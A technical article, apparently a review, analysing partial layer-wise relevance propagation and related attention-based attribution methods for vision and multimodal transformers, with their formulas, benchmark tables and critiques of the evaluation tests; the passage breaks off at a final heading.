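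Dividing by $O[i,d]$ brings back the problem of small denominators, because values in a real model, unlike those in the example, can be positive or negative and can nearly cancel. If two patches each have an attention weight of 0.5 and their values in one coordinate are 2 and −1.9, they contribute 1 and −0.95, and the output is only 0.05. A relevance of 1 at that output becomes 20 for one patch and −19 for the other. If no other coordinate offsets this, clipping removes the −19 and leaves the 20, so a head that received very little relevance can dominate the average.

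### Doubling in attention products

The same rule with the roles of the two factors exchanged gives the relevance of the values:

$$R_V[j,d]=V[j,d]\sum_i A[i,j]\,\frac{R_O[i,d]}{O[i,d]}.$$

The entries of $R_A$ sum to the total relevance of the head's output, and so do the entries of $R_V$, so the two matrices together contain twice that relevance. Chefer and colleagues prove that this doubling happens whenever the rule is applied to a product of two activation matrices.

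In the last block, the two copies agree token by token. Only the [CLS] row has relevance, so adding up $R_V[j,d]$ over the coordinates of token $j$ gives exactly $R_A[\text{CLS},j]$. In the example, patch 2 has a relevance of 0.53 for the first class whether the credit goes to its attention weight or its value. The heatmap before clipping therefore doesn't depend on how credit is divided between the two, which was a doubtful step in Voita and colleagues' rules. It also doesn't change if the value matrix is multiplied by ten and the next matrix is divided by ten, because $O$ grows along with $V$.

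Doubling does harm only if propagation continues with both copies. In the plain LRP rules that Hugging Face hosts alongside the copied model code, the softmax passes relevance on unchanged, so the relevance of the attention weights doubles again at the product of queries and keys. A relevance of 1 that enters the attention step leaves it as 3, with 1 each on the queries, keys and values. If half of the relevance in each block went through attention and half through the residual connection, the total would double in every block. ViT-base, the model in the paper's image experiments, has 12 blocks, so a relevance of 1 would grow to 4,096.

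Relevance that went through attention three times would grow by a factor of 27, while relevance that stayed on the residual connections would not grow. Dividing by the total at the end would not correct this uneven growth, so the final heatmap would exaggerate whatever reached the input through many attention steps. Partial LRP avoids this distortion because it reads the attention relevance of one block and never recombines it with the relevance of the values.

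### Exploding shares in residual sums

Chefer and colleagues show how extreme the two shares of a residual sum can become with an example in which the branches contribute $e^a$ and $1-e^a$, which always sum to 1. For $a=5$ the contributions are about 148.4 and −147.4, and if the sum has a relevance of 1, the branches receive these same amounts as relevance. Propagation then continues from two large numbers of opposite sign, and a small relative error in either can exceed the total relevance of 1.

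Each ViT block contains two residual sums, so full LRP in ViT-base propagates relevance through 24 of them. Partial LRP goes through only the two in the last block. This reduces the risk of distortion but doesn't remove it, because one bad sum above the last attention map can still distort $R_O$ and therefore the heatmap.

Chefer and colleagues' remedy for both problems is to rescale the relevance of the two operands after each product or residual sum. Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the total relevances that the rule gives to operands $u$ and $v$, and let $S$ be the total that arrived. The normalized relevance of entry $j$ of $u$ is

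$$\bar R^{u}_j=R^{u}_j\cdot\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u},$$

and the formula for $v$ is the same with the two operands exchanged. The last factor first rescales each operand to the full total $S$. The middle factor then gives each operand a fraction of $S$ according to the size of its original total, and since these fractions add up to one, the result conserves relevance.

For an attention product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $S$, so the formula halves all the relevances. The copied code on Hugging Face does this by dividing by two. In the residual example, the branch with 148.4 now gets 0.502 and the branch with −147.4 gets 0.498. These values are no longer extreme, but the second branch, which had lowered the sum, now has almost the same positive relevance as the first. Chefer and colleagues present keeping each operand's total between zero and $S$ as an advantage. This is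 reasonable for numerical stability, but the normalized totals no longer distinguish a branch that supported the class from one that opposed it.

The bound also applies only to totals, not to single entries. Suppose one branch contributes 100 and −99 to two neurons, the other contributes −99 and 100, and both neurons have a relevance of 1. Each branch's total is 1, so the normalization multiplies every entry by 1 and leaves the 100s and −99s unchanged. The normalization therefore removes explosions in a branch's total but can miss those that cancel within a branch.

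### Mixed tokens and bypassed relevance

Partial LRP stops at the last block, so it leaves out how the eleven earlier blocks mixed information between patches. If the token for a patch of sky has collected information about the bird next to it, the last attention map may draw heavily on the sky position, and the heatmap will then highlight the sky. This relevance is correct for the token at that position but misleading about the image. Residual connections reduce the problem because they let a patch's original content remain in its own token. That probably helps explain why last-layer maps can look sensible, but the method does not measure how much of the original content remains.

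The map also leaves out part of the last block. The final [CLS] vector is the sum of what [CLS] already contained and what the last attention step and feed-forward network add. The older content may also have come from patches, through earlier attention steps. If three quarters of the relevance at the attention step's residual sum stays with the older content, the heatmap accounts for only the remaining quarter. On a related point, *SkipPLUS* (2024) reports that recent studies have called raw last-layer attention unreliable because self-attention is only a small part of a transformer block. Partial LRP improves on raw attention by accounting for the values and the layers above, but it also covers only one attention step.

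### Transformer attribution

Chefer and colleagues designed transformer attribution to cover all blocks. It propagates relevance through the whole network with the normalized rules and records the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention maps in every block $b$. It also computes the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$, which measures how much the score of the chosen class would change if an attention weight rose slightly. For each block it then forms

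$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\text{mean}_h\left(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign sets negative results to zero, and the mean is over heads. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. As with partial LRP, the copied code clips before it averages.

The class also affects the map through the gradient. A patch with positive relevance disappears from a head's map if more attention to it would lower the class score. However, an entry with negative relevance and a negative gradient has a positive product, so clipping does not remove it and it counts as support.

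The method then multiplies the matrices of all $B$ blocks, numbered from the output downward:

$$C=\bar A^{(1)}\,\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}.$$

The [CLS] row of $C$ becomes the heatmap in the same way as before. Attention rollout uses the same product but replaces the gradient and relevance term with the average attention map, so its result can't depend on the class.

An example with two blocks and two patches shows what the product adds. Suppose the [CLS] row of the last block's matrix has 0.4 for patch A and 0.1 for patch B, and the row for A in the block below has 0.5 for B. All other entries match the identity matrix. A map of the last block alone would give A 0.4 and B 0.1. The product leaves A at 0.4 but raises B to $0.4\cdot0.5+0.1=0.3$, because it also counts B's contribution to [CLS] through A's position.

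The effect of this correction depends on the size of the entries. With numbers ten times smaller, B rises only from 0.01 to 0.012. Small entries are likely in a real network because the normalization keeps total relevance at 1 in each layer, and this total is spread over many attention entries and then averaged over 12 heads. Large gradients could offset this. If the entries are small, the heatmap is close to a plain sum of the [CLS] rows from all the blocks. It then includes information that [CLS] collected in earlier blocks, which partial LRP leaves out, but it does little to trace how the patches mixed with one another.

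## How partial LRP scored on image and text classifiers

Chefer and colleagues compared partial LRP with transformer attribution and four older methods in two image tests and one text test. On images, partial LRP scored below transformer attribution, about the same as attention rollout, and far above full LRP. Later papers adopted partial LRP as a baseline from this comparison.

### Results on images

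Chefer and colleagues ran both directions of the perturbation test with a pre-trained ViT-base on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed from 10% to 90% of the pixels and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class scored highest. The area under the resulting accuracy curve is proportional to the average accuracy over that range.

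The segmentation test treats a heatmap as a guess at the object's outline. Chefer and colleagues compared each map with the annotated outline in ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 images from 445 categories, and used three measures:

- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly labeled as object or background, where every pixel with relevance above the map's mean counts as object.
- Intersection over union divides the number of pixels in both the guessed and the true region by the number in either. The mean of this ratio (mIoU) is normally taken over object and background.
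- Mean average precision (mAP) needs no threshold. The pixels are ranked by relevance, and at each object pixel one computes the share of pixels so far that belong to the object. These shares are averaged.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, four of them on the object, and a heatmap marks three pixels, two of them on the object. Two object pixels and five background pixels are labeled correctly, so pixel accuracy is 70%. The intersection over union is 2/5 for the object and 5/8 for the background, so the mean (mIoU) is 51%.

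The table lists the results in percent. The masking columns are for maps of the predicted class. Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks, weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients. Chefer and colleagues adapted it by treating the [CLS] row of each head in the last block as a feature map.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
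|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Full LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |

Full LRP did little better than chance. A random order of removal has the same expected area in both directions, and full LRP's two areas differ by only 1.55 points, compared with 30.85 for partial LRP. Its pixel accuracy is also close to the 50% expected from labeling each pixel by coin toss. Stopping at the last attention map therefore improved the scores greatly, as expected if doubled relevance and exploding residual shares build up from block to block. But full LRP used the plain LRP rules, so its low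 scores are evidence against using those rules in a deep transformer rather than against propagating through every block. Transformer attribution also propagates through every block, but with normalized rules, and it scored best.

Raw attention is the closest comparison for partial LRP because both use the [CLS] row of the same attention map. Weighting that row by relevance raised mIoU from 46.37 to 57.94 and improved every other score. Partial LRP also scored higher than rollout in pixel accuracy and mIoU, and did slightly better when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Rollout did better by 2.61 points when the least relevant pixels were removed first, and by 0.09 in mAP.

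### Separating the gradient from the layers

Transformer attribution extends partial LRP by multiplying relevance by the gradient and combining all blocks. Chefer and colleagues tested variants that each lack one of these additions. One variant multiplies relevance by the gradient but uses only the last block. Another combines all blocks but multiplies relevance by the attention weights instead of their gradients.

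| Heatmap | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Gradient × relevance, last block | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32 | 85.25 | 59.93 |
| Attention × relevance, all blocks | 18.23 | 52.88 | 77.66 | 85.66 | 59.88 |
| Gradient × relevance, all blocks | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

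Replacing partial LRP with the gradient-weighted map of the same block raises mIoU by 1.99 points, and including the other blocks adds another 2.02. In the masking test, the first step accounts for 1.63 of the 2.61 points gained when the most relevant pixels are masked first, and for 1.94 of the 3.67 gained when the least relevant are masked first. Combining gradients with relevance thus accounts for only about half of the full method's advantage over partial LRP. Chefer and colleagues conclude that it accounts for most of their method's advantage, which is true in comparison with raw attention and Grad-CAM.

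Even that half may not be due to the gradient alone, because the propagation rules differ too. Partial LRP uses the usual LRP rules, while both variants use the modified rule for negative inputs and the normalization. The normalization can change the last map by shifting the balance between the feed-forward network and its residual connection. The paper has no result for the last block's relevance under the new rules without a gradient, which would isolate the effect of the rules.

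The table allows a rough estimate of how much the new rules contribute to the full method's gain over partial LRP. Both variants include the rules, so adding the variants' gains over partial LRP counts the rules' contribution twice. If contributions simply add up, the amount by which this sum exceeds the full method's gain is the part due to the rules. For mIoU, the variants gain 1.99 and 1.94 and the full method gains 4.01, so there is no excess. The excess is 0.43 points in one direction of the masking test and 0.66 in the other. The rules would then explain less than a fifth of the improvement. This is only a guess, because gradients and layers probably interact and the second variant also multiplies by attention.

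In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar ablation on attention weights without any LRP, so propagation rules could not affect the results. Their measure, SaCo, sorts the pixels into groups by relevance and removes each group separately. For every pair of groups, the difference in relevance counts as positive if removing the more relevant group lowers the model's confidence at least as much as removing the other, and as negative otherwise. The score is the sum of these differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it lies between −1 and 1. Averaged over three vision transformers on ImageNet, attention in the last block scored 0.18. Combining all layers raised this to 0.25, adding gradients instead raised it to 0.38, and doing both raised it to 0.46. The gradient mattered much more than the layers here, perhaps because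 raw attention contains no information about the output, whereas partial LRP already has some.

Chefer and colleagues also applied the gradient-weighted map to a single block near the input. This scored an mIoU of 39.06, about 21 points lower than applying it to the last block.

### Nearly the same map for every class

Chefer and colleagues ran the masking test twice, once with maps of the class the model had predicted and once with maps of the correct class. A method that responds to the class should do better with the correct class. Transformer attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04 on the score where lower is better and from 54.16 to 55.04 on the score where higher is better. Grad-CAM improved by half a point on each. Partial LRP scored 19.64 and 50.49 both times, so its maps are insensitive to the class, although its formula starts from the chosen class.

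The test is less sensitive than it looks, because the predicted and correct classes are the same for most images. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), a ViT-base with the same patch size classified 81.43% of the ImageNet images correctly. At that accuracy, only about 9,300 of the 50,000 images could affect the comparison, and transformer attribution's gain of 0.99 points over all images would correspond to about 5 points on those images. Partial LRP's score did not change to two decimal places, so it must have ranked the pixels in nearly the same order for both classes, unless gains and losses cancelled out. Cancellation is unlikely, because in Chefer and colleagues' photographs of two objects from different classes, partial LRP highlights much the same regions for both.

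Because partial LRP is class-insensitive, its better scores than raw attention probably come from a weighting of heads and values that is similar for all classes, rather than from evidence for a particular class. A user would therefore learn little from its map about which part of a photograph made the model answer "cat" rather than "dog".

The image scores also do little to penalize insensitivity to the class. Rollout produces the same map for every class, yet it scores close to partial LRP or better on most measures. In a photograph with one prominent object, a map of that object will usually be a decent map of the labeled class too.

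### Agreement with human markings

The text test used a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews come from Movie Reviews, one of seven text datasets in the *ERASER* benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). In each dataset, people marked rationales, meaning the passages that support the right answer. Movie Reviews has 200 test reviews.

Chefer and colleagues selected the $k$ most relevant tokens, with $k$ from 10 to 80, and compared them with the marked ones by token-F1. This is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of selected tokens that people marked, and recall, the share of marked tokens that were selected. If $m$ tokens are marked and $c$ of the selected ones are among them,

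$$F_1=\frac{2c}{k+m}.$$

The highest possible score depends heavily on $k$. When DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the evidence in 50 validation reviews, the markings covered 19% of the text, or about 150 tokens in a review of average length. For such a review, selecting 10 tokens, all correct, would score 20/160, or 0.125, while selecting 80, all correct, would score 0.70. As expected, every method improved as $k$ grew. Transformer attribution scored highest at every $k$, but Chefer and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, so exact figures for partial LRP are not available.

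In an appendix, they note that partial LRP is also class-insensitive on text and say this helps it in the test. It highlights both positive and negative words in the same sentence, which they argue matches the annotations better because annotators had to mark complete sentences. A method that separates positive and negative evidence would select only some of those words and lose recall.

This explanation is plausible, but it wrongly assumes that the rationales in Movie Reviews are whole sentences. DeYoung and colleagues state that they are marked as spans, unlike those in most of their datasets. A marked span averages 7.7 tokens in the training set and 12.8 in the exhaustive markings, whereas a sentence averages about 21. The advantage could still exist within a phrase, since a span such as "charming but joyless" contains both positive and negative words. BERT's tokenizer also splits "joyless"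 into "joy" and "less", which Chefer and colleagues found to support opposite sides. They did not measure how much partial LRP gains from either effect.

The length of the reviews is a further problem. They average 774 tokens, but the BERT model could take at most 512, so it presumably never received the end of many reviews. No method can find relevance in the missing words.

Agreement with people does not prove that an explanation is faithful to the model. DeYoung and colleagues scored three explanation methods on a BERT-based classifier for Movie Reviews, first by agreement with human rationales and then by the average drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked tokens were removed. Attention agreed best with people (0.42), followed by gradients (0.39) and LIME (0.28), which fits a simple model to predictions on altered inputs. The order was reversed for the drop in confidence, with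 0.19 for LIME, 0.14 for gradients and 0.13 for attention. A high token-F1 for partial LRP would therefore be weak evidence that it identifies the words BERT used.

The segmentation scores have the same limitation, since a faithful map scores badly if the classifier relies only on a bird's beak or on the background. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that it is unclear whether a heatmap should cover the whole object or only the few places that decide the label. The measures they chose reward covering the whole object. They also favor methods that score 196 patches and interpolate between them, because this produces smooth blobs. Full LRP assigns relevance to single pixels, so its lower scores may be partly due to grainy maps rather than wrong locations.

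### Masked images as unfamiliar inputs

The masking test measures the model's own behavior, but on images unlike any it was trained on. Hesse and colleagues estimated how much this matters by training models further on images with one missing square. Before this training, deleting the most damaging square lowered the accuracy of their ViT-base from 81.43% to 57.92%, a drop of 23.5 points. Afterward, the drop was 18.2 points, from 82.74% to 64.55%. More than a fifth of the original loss was therefore apparently due to unfamiliarity with blank squares, although the extra training may also have taught the model to rely on other evidence. The effect could be much larger in the test by Chefer and colleagues, which removes up to 90% of an image.

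Hesse and colleagues point out that masks can also add information, because a mask shaped by the image's content may reveal the class. If a heatmap covers a bird exactly, masking the relevant pixels leaves a black bird-shaped hole that the model may still recognize. The more closely a heatmap follows the object, the more this could worsen its score.

To measure how far such effects distort the rankings, Hesse and colleagues removed one square at a time and correlated each square's relevance with the resulting drop in the class score. On a convolutional network, the rankings of methods before and after the additional training had a correlation of 0.89, so most of the order stayed the same. On ViT-base, transformer attribution tied for first place in the corrected test and rollout ranked in the middle, which supports the original finding that transformer attribution is the better of the two.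 They did not test partial LRP.

Wu and colleagues found a more serious problem with common masking scores. They assigned each pixel a random relevance score and tested the resulting maps alongside ten real methods. On average across three vision transformers, the random maps scored about as well as advanced methods, and sometimes better than partial LRP and transformer attribution. In one example, removing the 30% of pixels ranked most relevant cut the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the ranking came from transformer attribution, raw attention or random relevance.

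One likely reason is that random maps scatter the masked pixels, which damages the whole image at once. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that random masking made the scores of VGG-16, a convolutional network, fall quickly at first, and links part of the decline in such tests to isolated pixels. A map can therefore score well in one masking order without identifying anything important. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, was the best method when the most relevant pixels were masked first and the worst when they were masked last.

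Partial LRP's original results are less vulnerable to this objection because they were good in both directions, which a random order cannot achieve. Partial LRP also scored higher than random maps on SaCo, with 0.31 on ImageNet against near zero for the random maps. But Chefer and colleagues did not include a random baseline, so their table does not show how much damage the masking itself did.

What replaces the masked pixels also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared variants of a masking test on satellite images and gave each a reliability score. Removing the least relevant regions first and filling them with the mean value scored highest, at 0.75. Removing the most relevant regions first scored 0.64 with the mean and 0.61 with black. The study suggests that removing the most relevant regions first can fail to affect the classifier's output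 when other large regions contain similar information. If the same holds for ImageNet, the more reliable column is the one in which rollout beats partial LRP. That is far from certain, because satellite scenes are unusually repetitive.

Transformers accept any number of tokens, so a test could drop patches entirely instead of filling them with replacement values. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023) does this to build its heatmaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, compares black, white and minimum-intensity masks with a version that blocks the removed patches inside the attention computation. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method for vision transformers, still uses the older deletion protocol of Chefer and colleagues.

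### Differences too small to rank

Chefer and colleagues give no error estimates. Full LRP trails partial LRP by more than 20 points in the main masking test, too much to be chance, but the gap between partial LRP (19.64) and rollout (20.05) is small enough that it could be. Each image's score lies between 0 and 1 and the average is about 0.2, so the standard error over 50,000 images is at most about 0.18 points per method. If the two methods' scores were unrelated, the 95% margin for their difference could be as large as 0.5 points, more than the gap of 0.41. The true margin is probably smaller, because both methods were tested on the same images and tend to do badly on the same ones. A paired comparison of their scores on each image would show whether the gap is larger than chance would explain.

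Newer studies often report statistical checks that are missing here. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* gives 95% confidence intervals. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) averages over five random seeds and applies a paired significance test. It also computes a combined score by subtracting the area under the curve when the most relevant pixels are removed first from the area when the least relevant are removed first. On the original figures, this gives 33.05 for rollout and 30.85 for partial LRP, so rollout does better on the combined score, while partial LRP does better when only the removal of the most relevant pixels first is considered.

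The ranking of methods can also depend on how content is removed, so statistical error is only part of the uncertainty. In *Inpainting the Gaps*, Badisa and Channappayya (2024) removed whole parts of objects, such as a head or a wing, and used a generative model to fill the holes with plausible background. On ViT-base, rollout did better than partial LRP when the most relevant parts were removed first (22.74 against 23.66), and partial LRP did better when the least relevant were removed first (26.07 against 25.37). Both results are the opposite of those from 2021. All eight methods scored within two points of each other when the most relevant parts were removed first, so neither study gives a firm reason to prefer partial LRP or rollout over the other.

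## Partial LRP as a baseline in later comparisons

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) compared partial LRP with raw attention, rollout, transformer attribution and a new gradient-based method that needs no LRP. The tests used models that answer questions about images and a model that detects objects. Partial LRP had clearly beaten raw attention on ViT, but in these tests it clearly beat raw attention only for the text input of one model, and it did worse than raw attention in object detection.

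### Choosing the last attention map

VisualBERT combines the words of a question and the regions of an image into one sequence and uses only self-attention, so all tokens can attend to each other. The [CLS] row of its last attention map has an entry for every word and region, so partial LRP works the same way as in ViT.

LXMERT keeps words and image regions in separate streams, which exchange information through co-attention. Co-attention takes queries from one stream and keys and values from the other. Word scores come from the row for [CLS], the first text token, in the last text self-attention map. Region scores come from the [CLS] row of the last text-to-image attention map. The paper does not state these choices for partial LRP, but they follow from its general procedure for [CLS].

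In LXMERT, unlike in ViT, the [CLS] row does not hold all the relevance when the method scores image regions, because self-attention among the words follows each co-attention step. If the word "ball" draws on the region that shows a ball, and [CLS] then draws on "ball", the region influences the answer without appearing in the [CLS] row of the co-attention map.

DETR detects objects with an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that starts from a set of queries. Each query can become one detected object. The explanation for a detection is its query's row in the decoder's last map over image regions. Two objects in the same image have different rows, so even a class-insensitive method can give them different maps.

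### Attention weights in place of relevance

The gradient-based method changes one term of transformer attribution. It multiplies the gradient by the attention map itself, where transformer attribution uses the map's relevance:

$$\bar A=\text{mean}_h\left(\nabla A\odot A\right)^{+}.$$

Later papers call the method GAE or Transformer-MM. For a model with text tokens $t$ and image tokens $i$, it keeps four matrices. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ record how tokens of the same kind influence each other and start as identity matrices. $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ record influence between text and image and start at zero. Each self-attention step among the words updates two of them:

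$$R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A R^{tt},\qquad R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+\bar A R^{ti}.$$

The first update builds the same product over blocks as transformer attribution. The second accounts for self-attention passing image information from one text token to another. Suppose that before the last self-attention step, the image region showing the ball has a score of 0.1 in the [CLS] row of $R^{ti}$ and 0.4 in the "ball" row, and that the entry of $\bar A$ from [CLS] to "ball" is 0.5. The region's score in the [CLS] row then rises to $0.1+0.5\cdot0.4=0.3$.

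A co-attention step from text to image uses two further rules:

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{T}\bar A\,\bar R^{ii},\qquad R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A R^{it}.$$

To get $\bar R$, the method subtracts the identity matrix from $R$, rescales each row to sum to one, and adds the identity back. Multiplying by gradients makes the entries small, so without this step a token's own content would far outweigh what it collected from other tokens. Models with only self-attention, such as ViT and VisualBERT, need just the first of the four rules and no rescaling.

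In the last block, gradient times attention has almost the same formula as partial LRP. For one head and a class score $f$, it gives

$$A[i,j]\sum_d V[j,d]\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial O[i,d]},$$

while partial LRP has $R_O[i,d]/O[i,d]$ in place of the derivative. Under the basic LRP rule, the ratio of relevance to activation passes backward through linear layers and ReLUs exactly as a gradient does. If the last block contained nothing else above its attention step, the two maps would be proportional before clipping. GELU, LayerNorm and other LRP rules break this equality, but the relevance of an attention map still contains much of what its gradient would provide.

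### Visual question answering

Chefer and colleagues ran perturbation tests on 10,000 randomly chosen questions from the validation set of VQA, a collection of questions about images. They removed either words or image regions in order of relevance, left the other input intact, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The table also includes their ViT results for maps of the predicted class. "Most" means they removed the most relevant tokens first, so a lower area is better. "Least" means they removed the least relevant tokens first, so a higher area is better.

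| Test | Gradient-based | Transformer attribution | Partial LRP | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT words, most | 21.61 | 21.68 | 24.22 | 32.56 | 39.29 |
| LXMERT words, least | 48.70 | 48.24 | 45.15 | 38.32 | 32.05 |
| LXMERT regions, most | 51.10 | 52.75 | 52.82 | 54.17 | 57.23 |
| LXMERT regions, least | 63.24 | 61.46 | 60.90 | 61.34 | 58.64 |
| VisualBERT words, most | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.85 | 36.52 | 40.77 |
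| VisualBERT words, least | 52.79 | 49.68 | 46.51 | 46.99 | 40.93 |
| VisualBERT regions, most | 49.90 | 49.39 | 51.22 | 50.85 | 58.41 |
| VisualBERT regions, least | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.42 | 67.68 | 67.44 |
| ViT, most | 17.32 | 17.03 | 19.64 | 23.99 | 20.05 |
| ViT, least | 54.61 | 54.16 | 50.49 | 45.55 | 53.10 |

Weighting the last map by relevance helped on LXMERT's words, where partial LRP beat raw attention by 8.3 and 6.8 points. On VisualBERT, partial LRP trailed raw attention in all four tests, though never by more than half a point. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of one method's score can be as large as 0.5 points, so these gaps may be due to chance. It is safest to assume the two maps rank VisualBERT's tokens about equally well. This would follow from the formula for partial LRP if the value vectors shared a large common component, but the paper does not examine the values.

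Partial LRP did better than rollout in seven of the eight question-answering tests and trailed by 0.02 points in the other. Beating rollout on words is weak evidence for partial LRP, because rollout ranked words no better than a random order would. On LXMERT, removing the words that rollout ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. On VisualBERT, removing either group did about the same damage.

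The image tests separate the methods less well. The models can answer many questions from the text alone, so accuracy stays well above zero even when every image region is removed. When LXMERT's least relevant regions are removed first, the best and worst of these methods score less than five points apart, compared with almost 17 points for words.

Transformer attribution is also computed differently for LXMERT's image regions. Its product over blocks covers only self-attention, so Chefer and colleagues applied it to the last co-attention map alone. This makes it much like partial LRP with a gradient added, and the two differ by only 0.07 and 0.56 points in this test. For words, transformer attribution combines all the self-attention blocks and leads partial LRP by 2.5 and 3.1 points.

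Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary, because the gradient-based method matches or beats transformer attribution without it. The results support this for maps that already include a gradient. The gradient-based method did better in eight of the ten tests and was worse by about half a point or less in the other two. It is also easier to use, since it requires only attention maps and their gradients, while LRP needs a custom version of every layer. Relevance can still matter when there is no gradient, since the results for partial LRP and raw attention differ greatly on ViT and on LXMERT's words.

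### Object masks from DETR

For DETR, Chefer and colleagues turned each heatmap into a mask and compared it with the outline of the detected object. The masks had to come from the explanations because DETR had learned only to draw boxes around objects. To separate object from background, they used Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that makes the values on each side as uniform as possible. They used 5,000 validation images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and kept detections to which the model gave a probability above 50%.

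The scores count objects instead of pixels. A mask is correct if its intersection over union with the true outline reaches a threshold. Average precision (AP) ranks the masks by the model's confidence and averages the share of correct ones as more of the real objects are found. Average recall (AR) is the share of real objects that have a correct mask. MSCOCO averages both scores over thresholds that normally start at 0.5. Chefer and colleagues lowered the start to 0.2 because the older methods were only slightly better than chance at the stricter setting. They gave no separate results for small objects.

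| Method | AP | AP, medium | AP, large | AR | AR, medium | AR, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 19.3 | 23.9 | 33.2 |
| Transformer attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 11.7 | 21.8 | 10.8 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 8.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

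Partial LRP did worse than raw attention on every measure. Both found medium-sized objects at least twice as often as large ones, although DETR's own boxes were better for large objects. This is probably because both maps highlight a few spots rather than the whole object. If two patches are much brighter than the rest, Otsu's method keeps only those two. The overlap is then 0.4 for an object of five patches, which passes the lowest threshold, but only 0.1 for an object of 20 patches, which fails. A low score here may therefore mean that the map is concentrated, which is not a fault if the model relies on a few spots.

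Transformer attribution again used only the last co-attention map, but this time found large objects more than twice as often as partial LRP (19.4 against 8.0). The gradient therefore seems to matter much more in DETR than on LXMERT's regions. The gradient-based method, which also follows attention through the earlier layers, reached 33.2.

### Partial LRP under SaCo

Wu and colleagues made the most detailed later comparison on vision transformers. Their SaCo score measures whether groups of pixels with more relevance also have more influence on the model's confidence. They averaged their ImageNet results over ViT-base, the larger ViT-L, and DeiT-B, which is a variant of ViT-base with a different training procedure. They replaced removed pixels with the image's mean value. For their main results, they divided each image's pixels into ten groups, but they also tried five and twenty. The table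 lists eight of the ten methods they compared. ATTCAT combines attention weights with token features and their gradients.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
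| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| Full LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Partial LRP outperforms rollout, raw attention and full LRP at every group size. Its lead over rollout shrinks from 0.13 with five groups to 0.03 with 20, and ATTCAT overtakes it once there are ten groups. Partial LRP therefore separates broad regions of high and low influence better than it ranks small ones. This is consistent with the heatmap having only 196 independent values, which leaves about ten patches in each of 20 groups.

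The near-zero SaCo scores of full LRP, which propagates relevance to the input along every path, and CP-LRP, which uses only the value path, may not mean that stopping at the last attention map is better, because SaCo groups individual pixels. If a map's relevance is grainy at the pixel level, each group is scattered over the whole image, and removing any group does similar damage. Such a map can score near zero even if it would rank whole patches correctly. Averaging relevance within each patch before computing SaCo would make the comparison fairer.

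The ablation in the same study also compares partial LRP directly with the most similar method, attention times gradient in the last block, which scored 0.38 with ten groups. Both methods use the last attention map and differ only in how they weight it. Weighting by a simple gradient did better here than weighting by relevance, which weakens the case for partial LRP as a practical tool. A masking test of the same maps would be needed to show whether the advantage depends on SaCo.

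Inpainting the Gaps, by Badisa and Channappayya, also compared partial LRP with rollout on ViT-base. As described earlier, the results were mixed and the differences small. Together, these later studies confirm that partial LRP is better than the original form of full LRP, but whether it is better than rollout depends on the model and the test.

### What the label "LRP" refers to

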